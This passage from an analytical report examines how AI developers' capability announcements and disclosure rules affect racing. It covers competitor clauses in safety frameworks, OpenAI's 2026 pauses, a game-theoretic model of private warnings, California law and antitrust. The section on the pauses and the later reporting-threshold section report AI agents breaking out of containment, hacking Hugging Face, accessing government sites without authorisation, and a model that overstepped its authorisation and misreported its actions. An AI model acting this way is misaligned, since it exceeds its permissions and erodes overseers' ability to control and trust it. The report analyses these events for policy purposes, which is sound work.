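- judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- keep its own safeguards at a more protective level

Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the clause included Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute. A serious argument for the clause is that safeguards on one company's model do little good if attackers can get the same help from another company's. A developer that held back its model would then lose customers to a less careful competitor and prevent little harm.

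Several developers can use this argument at once, and the risks they add can accumulate. Suppose one company releases an unprotected system that creates a 10% chance of catastrophe. A second company's poorly protected system might add only 2 percentage points, because most attackers already have what they need, and that company could call the increase too small to matter. If two more companies each add 2 points and reason the same way, the total reaches 16%.

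Companies can weaken their safeguards and still stay more protective than a rival. If two companies have safeguards rated 80 on some scale and a third releases a system with safeguards rated 40, both could drop to 50 and still be more protective than the third. People in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment reacted to unsafe opponents in a similar way.

The first condition protects best against exaggerated claims, because OpenAI would have to confirm that a rival's system is dangerous and poorly protected, which it could hardly do from a rumour. Anthropic's warning about Claude Mythos Preview would not have qualified either, because Anthropic restricted access to the model. The clause seems more likely to matter when a rival publishes a powerful model that anyone can download, since outsiders can test the model and its safeguards.

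The third condition is weaker because it depends on the company's own judgement. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, recommends which safeguards to require. Top management can accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. So the people who decide whether an increase in risk is meaningful work for the company that would lose business by waiting.

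OpenAI is not known to have used the clause, and any use should be visible because the company must acknowledge an adjustment. But under pressure, OpenAI may not need the clause, because it could accept weaker evidence that its safeguards work without changing the policy. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique on an online forum, argues that the document is not much of a commitment because it doesn't specify how sure OpenAI must be that those safeguards work.

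Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's safety policies also allow exceptions based on what rivals do. An earlier version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy let the company lower its safeguards if another developer had reached, or was about to reach, a dangerous capability without equivalent protection. TIME reported in February 2026 that a new version dropped Anthropic's promise not to train more powerful models until adequate safeguards were ready. Anthropic instead promised to delay development if it was leading the race and considered the risk of catastrophe significant. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that one-sided commitments made little sense while competitors pressed ahead. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 describes its protections as recommendations for the whole industry and says Google's adoption of them may depend on whether others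 adopt similar ones.

| Policy | What a competitor has to do | What the developer may then do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Release a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Lower its requirements, under four conditions |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Draw level or take the lead | Continue development that it might otherwise delay |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Fail to adopt similar protections | Hold back from adopting its own |

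Anthropic's rule is the most exposed to breakthrough claims because it depends on who is ahead. Suppose Anthropic believes it leads and is about to delay a dangerous model. If a competitor then announces something better, one of the two reasons for the delay disappears, even if the competitor has excellent safeguards. An exaggerated claim would have the same effect if Anthropic believed it. Anthropic could still choose to wait, but the policy would no longer require it to.

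The February change is also the clearest case of a developer loosening a written rule because of competition. But Kaplan cited competitors' general progress, and no single announcement seems to have prompted the change.

The law now limits such exceptions. In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), which covers its duties under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice for the European Union's AI Act. According to the document, the company still uses its older framework for its own approach to the gravest risks, including where that approach goes beyond the law. The competitor clause is in the older framework, so OpenAI could use it to relax its voluntary standards but not its legal duties.

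### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI repeatedly slowed itself down for safety reasons, at a time when its competitors were strong and active.

| Date | What prompted the decision | What OpenAI held back |
|---|---|---|
| August 7 | Tests of its Astra model could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities | Astra's development, until the right safeguards were in place |
| Announced August 18 | The Astra results and a security incident in July | Some training for two weeks, and its largest planned training run until further notice |
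| September 20 to October 1 | A research model gained limited internet access | Training and evaluation of its most capable models |
| September 28 | Poor results in alignment tests | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra |

Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI's written Preparedness Framework required the first decision, to slow the release. OpenAI also paused internal work that did not meet its stricter security requirements, so the threshold worked as intended, at least in this case.

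The July incident involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and showed that OpenAI could not rely on isolated computing environments alone to contain its strongest systems. OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the resulting security work brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". The pause applied to the latest models OpenAI intended to deploy and covered their reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trying things and being rewarded for success.

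OpenAI also increased its monitoring, which it estimated would use about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. Fortune (2026) reported that, under another new procedure, staff must pause a training run or test if they cannot show within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm. These are lasting burdens, and OpenAI's August statement does not make them conditional on competitors doing the same.

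The September pause was OpenAI's second in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. It began less than three weeks after the rumour that prompted OpenAI's attempt on the Millennium problems. OpenAI rushed to match a rival's rumoured result and stopped training its best models for safety reasons in the same month, so a company can evidently race on one project while becoming more careful on another.

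Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra was probably the hardest of these decisions commercially, since OpenAI had been expected to put the model into ChatGPT and its coding tool the following month. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, reports that it did worse than its predecessor in two tests, one of whether it stayed within what it was authorised to do and one of whether it reported its actions properly. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*. The model had become more persistent in finishing tasks, which makes a model more useful but also more likely to overstep its instructions.

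OpenAI has since acknowledged that stronger evidence requirements slow its releases, but says they give it more confidence to proceed. It made both points in its November statement, *Managing frontier AI risk*, as summarised in EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*.

These decisions are good evidence that competition doesn't always reduce safety margins, but weaker evidence that rivals' claims have no effect. If OpenAI would have paused for four weeks without competitors but paused for two because of them, outsiders would still see only a company being more careful than before.

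OpenAI had other reasons to slow down. In June the US government asked it to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and approve access customer by customer, according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI announced the GPT-6.1 Astra decision the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. By then it had disclosed that its agents had accessed government websites without authorisation, so another failure could have been very damaging.

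Computing power was also short. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that by September 11 OpenAI had stopped taking new subscribers for its $200 ChatGPT plan because demand for Astra was straining its capacity. A company that can't serve all its customers loses less by delaying a new model. The same report shows that the first slowdown was short, since customers were using Astra within five weeks of OpenAI's warning about the model's cyber capabilities.

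OpenAI paused twice, for about two weeks each time, although competitors could use the time to catch up. Not all of them stopped when OpenAI did. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic argued after the August pause that its own safeguards already prevented the kind of behaviour that might make a pause necessary. Altman later told staff that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals, though Siddiqui notes that agreement could be difficult.

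Setting a stricter rule in advance would make such decisions depend less on the mood at the time. On September 28, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers be required to document their safety evidence before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. If OpenAI adopts this rule without an exception for competitors, a rival's claim could still lead it to rush the documentation, but OpenAI would have to complete it before continuing.

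### General pressure or a particular claim

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the survey of 272 experts, found that competitive dynamics tied with dangerous capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks for the highest severity rating, 3.49 out of 5. On average, the experts who rated competitive dynamics put the chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, at 16.6%. They thought practical, cost-effective precautions by governments and companies would lower that chance to 7%, one of the largest falls for any of the 24 risks.

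These figures have limitations. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, and people who study racing may be unusually worried by it. When all the panelists chose their top three concerns, competitive dynamics did not rank in the top five overall. The survey took place in September 2025, so the experts could not take account of OpenAI's later pauses.

Even accurate figures would not isolate the effect of announcements. Suppose two experts both put the risk from competition at 17%. One thinks developers cut their testing when they hear of a rival's advance, while the other thinks they cut it because they know rivals exist, whether or not anyone announces anything. Fewer announcements would reduce the risk only in the first expert's view, but both experts would give the same answer in the survey. To distinguish the two views, researchers would have to ask each expert about two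 futures with the same companies and the same progress, one with early announcements and one in which developers kept quiet until launch.

Testing records could separate the two effects more directly. General pressure should shorten testing from one model to the next, whatever rivals announce. A claim should shorten it mainly for models that were close to release at the time. If a developer normally tested for 40 days but cut this to 25 whenever a rival announced something during the final month, the claims would be the likely cause. If testing fell from 40 days to 30 and then to 20 regardless of rivals' announcements, the claims probably would not be the cause.

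The press accounts give rough testing times for three OpenAI models: six months for GPT-4, about a week for the catastrophic-risk tests of GPT-4o, and less than a week for some testers of o3, a 2025 model. These figures cover different kinds of testing, so they are not strictly comparable. The steep drop came between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which is also the only one of the three with a reported link to a rival's event. Three models are far too few to tell how much of the drop would have happened anyway.

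## Disclosure practices that might weaken the response

A developer that doesn't want to provoke its rivals can announce an advance quietly or late, or tell only the people who need to act on it. Governments can also decide what developers must disclose, when, and to whom. These choices affect only the racing that claims cause, not the pressure that comes from knowing that strong competitors exist.

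### Quieter launches

Before it launched GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI was worried that racing between developers could lower safety standards, spread bad norms and bring powerful AI sooner, which the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) calls acceleration risk. It asked forecasters with strong records in forecasting competitions how changing the launch date, the publicity or the way it sold the model would affect concrete signs of acceleration. They expected less acceleration if OpenAI waited another six months, and also if it publicised GPT-4 more quietly than it had publicised GPT-3.

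These forecasts are hard to weigh because the report gives the direction of the effects but not their size. A reader can't tell whether a quieter launch would have achieved nearly as much as a long delay or hardly anything. OpenAI also called its approach experimental, and nobody can check the forecasts because GPT-4 launched only once.

OpenAI says acceleration risk was one reason it spent six months on safety research and testing, but it would surely have needed some of that time anyway. It did not then wait another six months.

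A quieter launch mainly reduces pressure from investors, customers and governments, because fewer of them hear about the advance and demand a response. It hides little from rival engineers, who can test the product themselves. OpenAI acknowledged that recent launches had shown the limits of quiet communications, particularly when a new capability is accessible. It didn't name the launches, but ChatGPT fits the description. OpenAI presented it as a research preview, but Google still declared a code red within weeks.

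OpenAI also concluded that GPT-4's main international effect would probably be to increase demand for competing products in other countries. Much of that demand would come from people using the model or hearing about it from others, so a quieter announcement could do little to prevent it.

### Holding back products and research

Anthropic went further in 2022, when it trained the first version of Claude and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) says the company began deploying Claude once the gap between it and the best public models had narrowed. Anthropic also generally did not publish research on making AI more capable, to avoid speeding up progress, and it tried to be careful about demonstrating new capabilities even when it didn't publish the methods.

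Withholding a product removes more sources of competitive pressure than launching it quietly, because customers can't demand that rivals match something they have never used, and rivals' engineers have nothing to test. Withholding research also keeps the method private, but it prevents outsiders from checking the work or building on it. These effects last only until word gets out or another company reaches the same point. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, so Anthropic's decision to hold back its own chatbot earlier that year delayed popular chatbots by well under a year.

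By delaying, Anthropic gave up the chance to be first, which could have made its caution more believable. A 2023 brief from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, examined costly signals, which are statements or actions that make the sender lose something if it fails to follow through. A company that gives up sales offers better evidence of caution than one that only promises it. But Anthropic explained its decision in March 2023, after ChatGPT had set off Google's response. An earlier explanation would itself have been a breakthrough claim, because it would have revealed that Anthropic had an impressive unreleased model.

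Anthropic's practice later changed. The Effective Altruism Forum post *What could be more topical on the EAF* argues that Anthropic's leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that the company would release only "second-best" models. According to the post, Anthropic then released Claude 3 Opus and later models that it described as advancing the frontier, without clearly acknowledging a change of policy. Anthropic's 2023 statement described what it had done with Claude and did not promise to stay behind its competitors, so the criticism rests largely on what its leaders said in private.

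By June 2026 Anthropic was releasing models at the frontier. Its Claude Fable 5 scored highest on Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult test of knowledge and reasoning, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. Five days before releasing it, Anthropic had argued that the world would benefit if developers could slow down or pause work on the most advanced models. But it indicated that it would not pause alone, because less cautious developers could then catch up.

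### A private channel for safety warnings

A developer can't always delay its news safely. If it discovers that its model can break into widely used software, defenders need to know quickly, even though a public warning may spur rivals on. Ding models what happens when the developer can warn defenders privately as well as publicly. The numerical example begins with public warnings only:

1. The developer tests its model, and there is a 20% chance that it finds solid evidence of a danger. If it does, there is a 70% chance that it has also reached an advanced stage that a rival could still match.
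2. The developer learns what a warning would cost it, for instance to verify the evidence and remove details that attackers could use. The cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 12.
3. The developer decides whether to warn. A warning brings it a return of 4, partly because the developer would itself suffer in an accident. If the rival responds by accelerating, the developer loses 3 if it is advanced and 1 if it is not.
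4. Defenders act on any warning, which cuts the chance of an industry-wide accident by 3 percentage points.
5. The rival sees whether a warning has appeared and decides whether to bring forward its next research investment. If it does so after a warning, the chance of an accident rises by 4 points.

The rival gains from accelerating only if it puts the chance that the developer is advanced above 60%. Advanced developers have more to lose from a chase, so they warn less often. Among developers with evidence of a danger, 18% of the advanced ones warn, compared with 28% of the others. A warning therefore lowers the rival's estimate from 70% to exactly 60%, which leaves it indifferent between accelerating and waiting. In equilibrium, it accelerates after 60.6% of warnings. On average, a warning removes 3 percentage points of accident risk, but the rival's acceleration adds back 2.4. Only about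 4% of developers' tests lead to a warning, so the overall risk of an accident falls by 0.024 percentage points.

Ding then adds a confidential channel that the rival cannot observe. A confidential report reaches fewer defenders than a public warning, so it cuts accident risk by 2 points instead of 3 and returns 3.75 to the developer instead of 4. An advanced developer that reports privately therefore gives up 0.25 but avoids the risk of losing 3. It does equally well with either channel when the rival accelerates after one public warning in twelve (8.3%). If the rival accelerated more often, every advanced developer would report privately, and public warnings would come only from developers the rival had no reason to race. If it accelerated less often, all advanced developers that warned would do so publicly, and the rival would want to accelerate after every public warning.

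With both channels, accident risk falls by 0.159 points, more than six times as much as before. By Ding's formulas, about four fifths of this reduction comes from public warnings, because each one now provokes so little acceleration, and the rest comes from confidential reports. The same formulas imply that if a developer could use only the narrower confidential channel, accident risk would fall by 0.125 points, so in this example offering both channels reduces risk more than replacing public warnings with private ones.

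### Why larger rewards can backfire

Governments might want to reward developers with money, good publicity or legal protection for warning about dangers. In Ding's example, a small reward for public warnings makes accidents less likely, but a large one makes them more likely than if nobody could warn. The table shows the effect when developers can warn only in public.

| Outside reward for a warning | Rival accelerates after a warning | Change in accident risk, percentage points |
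|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11% | −0.020 |
| 1.725 | 37.5% | −0.039 |
| 3.25 | 61% | −0.024 |
| 4.2 | 75% | 0 |
| 6.25 | 100% | +0.077 |

Without an outside reward, a developer warns only if, for the developer, the fall in accident risk outweighs the burden of warning and the harm from rivals trying to catch up. It therefore won't issue warnings that would make an accident more likely on balance. But it ignores the harm an accident would do to others, so it warns too rarely, and a modest reward helps correct this. A large reward gives it a reason to warn even when the resulting acceleration does more harm than the defenders can prevent.

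A regulator could easily miss the problem, because it would see more warnings, all of them true and from the same mix of developers as before, while each warning provoked more racing. A larger reward leads more advanced developers to warn, which gives the rival more reason to accelerate after a warning. The rival then accelerates more often, until enough advanced developers stop warning again to bring its estimate back to 60%. Once the rival accelerates after every warning, larger rewards bring in more warnings without making it any less likely to do so.

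Rewarding confidential reports as much as public warnings would avoid this problem. An advanced developer would still give up only 0.25 by reporting privately, however large the reward, so the rival would still accelerate after 8.3% of public warnings.

### What Ding's result depends on

Reports made through the confidential channel have to stay secret. In the example, only advanced developers use the channel, so a leaked report would be better evidence of progress than a public warning. A rival that learned of one would expect to gain 4 by accelerating, compared with nothing after a public warning. Secrecy may be difficult to maintain. CFR's *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War to Itself* describes reports that unauthorised parties had gained access to AI models that developers had restricted for security reasons.

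A public warning must also be worth only slightly more to the developer than a private one. If the difference were 1 instead of 0.25, the rival would accelerate after 33% of public warnings. If it were more than about 1.8, nobody would use the confidential channel. This seems like a serious limitation, because companies that need customers and investors may value public attention highly.

Ding assumes that a warning reveals only the danger, so the rival has to guess at the developer's progress. *The Deferral Trap* reports that Anthropic's warning about Claude Mythos Preview came with a 244-page description of the model. In such a case, a confidential channel would help only if the developer also kept the description confidential.

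The precise 60% estimate requires a single rival with a known cost of accelerating. Ding shows that if rivals' costs vary, a larger reward slightly raises their estimate of the developer's progress but still increases both warnings and acceleration. The more important condition is that advanced developers lose more than others when a rival speeds up. Without that difference, they would have no special reason to keep quiet or to prefer the private channel.

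The example's percentages are based on invented costs and benefits, so they don't estimate how often AI developers would respond. The useful idea in the model is that a private channel can make even public warnings less provocative.

### Getting private warnings to the right people

*Coordinated disclosure of dual-use capabilities* (O'Brien et al., 2024) proposes a central coordinator that would receive evidence that an AI system has a capability with dangerous uses. The coordinator would decide which reports mattered and pass them to defenders, such as government agencies and companies able to respond. Developers and others who discovered such capabilities could report them voluntarily or be required to by law. The aim is to give defenders as much time as possible before the capability spreads.

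A coordinator like this would keep news of position and feasibility from rivals while telling defenders about the hazard. But some defenders are also rivals. Google and Microsoft maintain some of the world's most widely used software and also develop AI, so a coordinator may have to choose between leaving users exposed and informing a competitor. It could reduce this problem by telling each company only about the flaws in its own products, without naming the model or developer that found them.

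Developers could also make early disclosures to governments. According to the Center for AI Safety, President Trump signed an executive order in June 2026 asking developers to give the government new models 30 days before general release. This would give officials time to test a model before rivals could use it.

Telling the government can also hurt a developer. Later that month the government ordered Anthropic to restrict Claude Fable 5 for foreign nationals, reportedly after warnings that Amazon researchers had found a way around its safeguards. Anthropic said that in practice it had to suspend access for every customer. The government may have been right to act, since the safeguards were meant to contain dangerous cyber capabilities. But a developer that expects bad news to lead to a shutdown has a reason to search less thoroughly for problems or to understate them.

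### Scheduled disclosure and the law

When the law sets the timetable for disclosures, developers can't time them to impress investors or unsettle a rival. Rivals also have less reason to wonder why a company has disclosed something or stayed silent. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025), the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, requires developers to publish some information and report some only to the state. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

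| What the developer must disclose | Who receives it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Its framework for managing catastrophic risk | The public | Continuously, with an explanation of any important change within 30 days |
| Summaries of risk assessments for a new model, and of outside evaluators' involvement | The public | By the time it releases the model |
| Summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using its models internally | The state's Office of Emergency Services, confidentially | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses |
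| Critical safety incidents | The same office, confidentially | Within 15 days |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

The law requires a developer to report what it has concluded about catastrophic risks from internal use, but not to describe more generally what its unreleased models can do. A model that could solve a famous mathematical problem might therefore not appear in any report. Rivals learn nothing from the confidential reports unless somebody leaks them.

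Ding's example offers some support for keeping reports about unreleased models private. If developers had to publish every dangerous finding at once, the rival's estimate of their progress would stay at 70% and the rival would accelerate every time. By the model's formulas, accident risk would then be 0.2 percentage points higher than with no warnings. Requiring developers to report the same findings through the narrower confidential channel would instead lower accident risk by 0.4 points. These calculations assume that developers test just as thoroughly when they know they must report what they find.

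Ding also recommends giving an oversight body confidential records of every evaluation, not just the findings a developer announces. The body could then see which kinds of findings developers withheld from the public. California's summaries provide some of this information, but developers choose what to emphasise in them.

The European Union also relies heavily on private reporting. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) notes that the EU's AI Act raises safety standards across companies by requiring them to evaluate the most powerful general-purpose models, reduce their risks and report on them. A voluntary code of practice sets out one way to comply. Companies that sign it send the EU's AI Office their safety framework, and a detailed report on each model by the time they put it on the market. They have to publish summaries only as far as this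 helps assess or reduce systemic risks.

The AI Act also requires a company to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model's training will exceed a set amount of computing power, which can be well before release. But the rules apply to companies that put such models on the European market, so most of the rules may not apply to a model that a developer uses only internally.

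Reporting thresholds can leave out serious events. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that when OpenAI's agents broke out of containment and hacked Hugging Face, the state said the incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold. Under the law, loss of control of a model counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to evade the developer's controls also counts, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

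New York and Illinois have also passed frontier AI laws on transparency and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the California law, says the law inspired both. The report describes the law as a way to gather evidence for later policy, with companies designing their own precautions and government checking what they say.

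California may soon require developers to disclose more. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes recommendations that would widen incident reporting, require independent testing during training and development as well as at release, and require transparency about the use of AI to automate AI research. Inspectors would then see much more of a developer's internal capability, and rivals would learn much more from an inspector's leak than from a leak of today's summaries.

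### Evidence standards for claims

Rivals sometimes respond to advances that nobody has made, as OpenAI did when it heard the exaggerated rumour about the Navier–Stokes problem. An evidence standard could reduce such mistakes by requiring a developer that announces a result to name the system, state how many attempts it made and how much help people gave, and let an outsider check the outcome. A system that solves a problem in 95 of 100 attempts is a much larger advance than one that solves it once in 100, but an announcement that mentions only the success makes them look the same.

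Better evidence also makes rivals more likely to respond to true claims. In the earlier example of an uncheckable claim, investing made sense for a firm if the claim had more than a one-in-three chance of being true. If 4 of every 10 such claims are true, rivals that can't tell which ones will invest in response to all 10, and a standard that exposes the false ones cuts this to 4. But if only 2 in 10 are true, rivals would ignore all of them without the standard and respond to 2 with it. An evidence standard therefore reduces racing only if rivals were already taking doubtful claims seriously, which the Navier–Stokes episode suggests they sometimes do.

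California law prohibits AI developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, but exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. It doesn't cover ordinary boasting about capabilities. Large developers face penalties of up to $1 million per violation, a small sum for a company raising billions.

Independent tests could discourage boasting without a new law if someone publishes the results. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests AI models, but officials reportedly told it in June 2026 to stop publishing its evaluations. Keeping results private may protect sensitive information, but it also removes a check on what developers say about themselves. California recently passed laws to set up a framework for independent verification organisations and a registry of AI auditors, who could do some of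 the same work.

### Mutual verification and competition law

Developers could also let one another, or a shared inspector, check what they are doing. Unlike secrecy, this would give rivals accurate information about each other's progress, so they need not assume the worst, and it could help sustain an agreement to hold back. For example, Anthropic's promise to delay dangerous models lasts only while it believes it has "a significant lead", as quoted in Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026), so reliable information about competitors would help prevent exaggerated claims from leading it to abandon that promise.

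In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models. Felstead points out that they tested only public models, so neither learned what the other had in development. Deeper checks would expose trade secrets. A shared auditor could reveal less by reporting only whether an unreleased model had crossed an agreed danger threshold, but rivals would still learn that someone had made an important advance.

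Competition law may also discourage developers from acting together on what they learn. The US Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits, but they normally skip this step and condemn agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output. An agreement to pause AI development could look like a restriction on output.

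Felstead applies the law to a scheme that Alaga and Schuett proposed in 2023. A developer whose model failed tests for dangerous capabilities would pause work on it, and other developers would hear of the failure and pause work on similar models. The legal risk depends on how the developers arrange this.

| Arrangement | Felstead's assessment |
|---|---|
| Each developer pauses voluntarily, without any agreement | Little risk |
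| Developers sign a contract to pause | Considerable risk that a court would condemn it outright |
| Each developer signs up with the same auditor, who tells them all when to pause | May amount to a joint restriction on output, though developers could argue that a court should weigh the benefits |
| A law requires the pause | No violation |

Disclosure may also raise antitrust concerns when competitors exchange commercially sensitive information. Schedules for training runs and releases are commercially sensitive, but they would also be among the best evidence that a company isn't racing. Reassurance from a sympathetic regulator would not remove the legal risk, because state governments and private parties can also bring cases. Anthropic has asked US regulators to clarify what kinds of safety cooperation they would permit.

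In its charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with, and start helping, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI first, but a rival can't count on this promise. Felstead thinks OpenAI could probably stop competing on its own without breaking the law, but helping would need the rival's consent, and the resulting agreement might count as a restriction on output. The charter also doesn't define which projects qualify or how close they must be, though it suggests that a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

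### The case against secrecy

Many people besides rivals have a legitimate interest in what AI systems can do. Workers may want to know whether a system could do their jobs, and voters can't judge whether regulation is adequate if they learn about new capabilities years late. The California Legislature found that public trust would benefit from greater awareness of frontier AI capabilities, and that voluntary reporting by developers had not been consistent enough to protect the public.

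Private warnings can miss some defenders. A coordinator can alert large software companies and government agencies, but it may not know about every hospital or volunteer programmer that relies on the vulnerable code. In Ding's example, each private warning prevents two thirds as much accident risk as a public one. If private warnings reached so few defenders that they prevented much less than that, the lost protection could outweigh the benefit of provoking rivals less.

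Outsiders also find it hard to tell whether a developer is keeping quiet for safety or for profit. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, it limited the model's help with developing advanced AI and initially planned to hide from users when these limits applied. The company said it was worried about accelerating AI development, while critics suggested it wanted to avoid helping competitors. After a backlash, Anthropic agreed to make the limits visible. Such suspicion can give rivals a reason to discount a company's other safety commitments.

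California's law deals with part of this problem by regulating what developers leave out of their public documents. A developer may remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and justify the removal, as far as it safely can. It must also keep the full version for five years. Readers then know that something is missing, and an investigator can later check whether the developer's reason was genuine.

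Hidden progress can itself make racing worse. American scientists worked on the atomic bomb without any German claim to provoke them, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model, a longer delay before rivals see one another's progress makes it more tempting to start racing. Secrecy may also keep rivals from learning about a gap until it is large. If a developer's lead leaks after a year of silence, rivals learn all at once that they are far behind, whereas quarterly reports would have let them respond or negotiate while the gap was still small.

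CSET argues that how a developer reveals a capability, and through which channel, matters as well as whether it does so. A developer could immediately publish a danger and its safeguards, send detailed capability results to a regulator, and keep its methods secret. Rivals would still learn that it had found something dangerous, but they would learn less about how far ahead it was or how to catch up.
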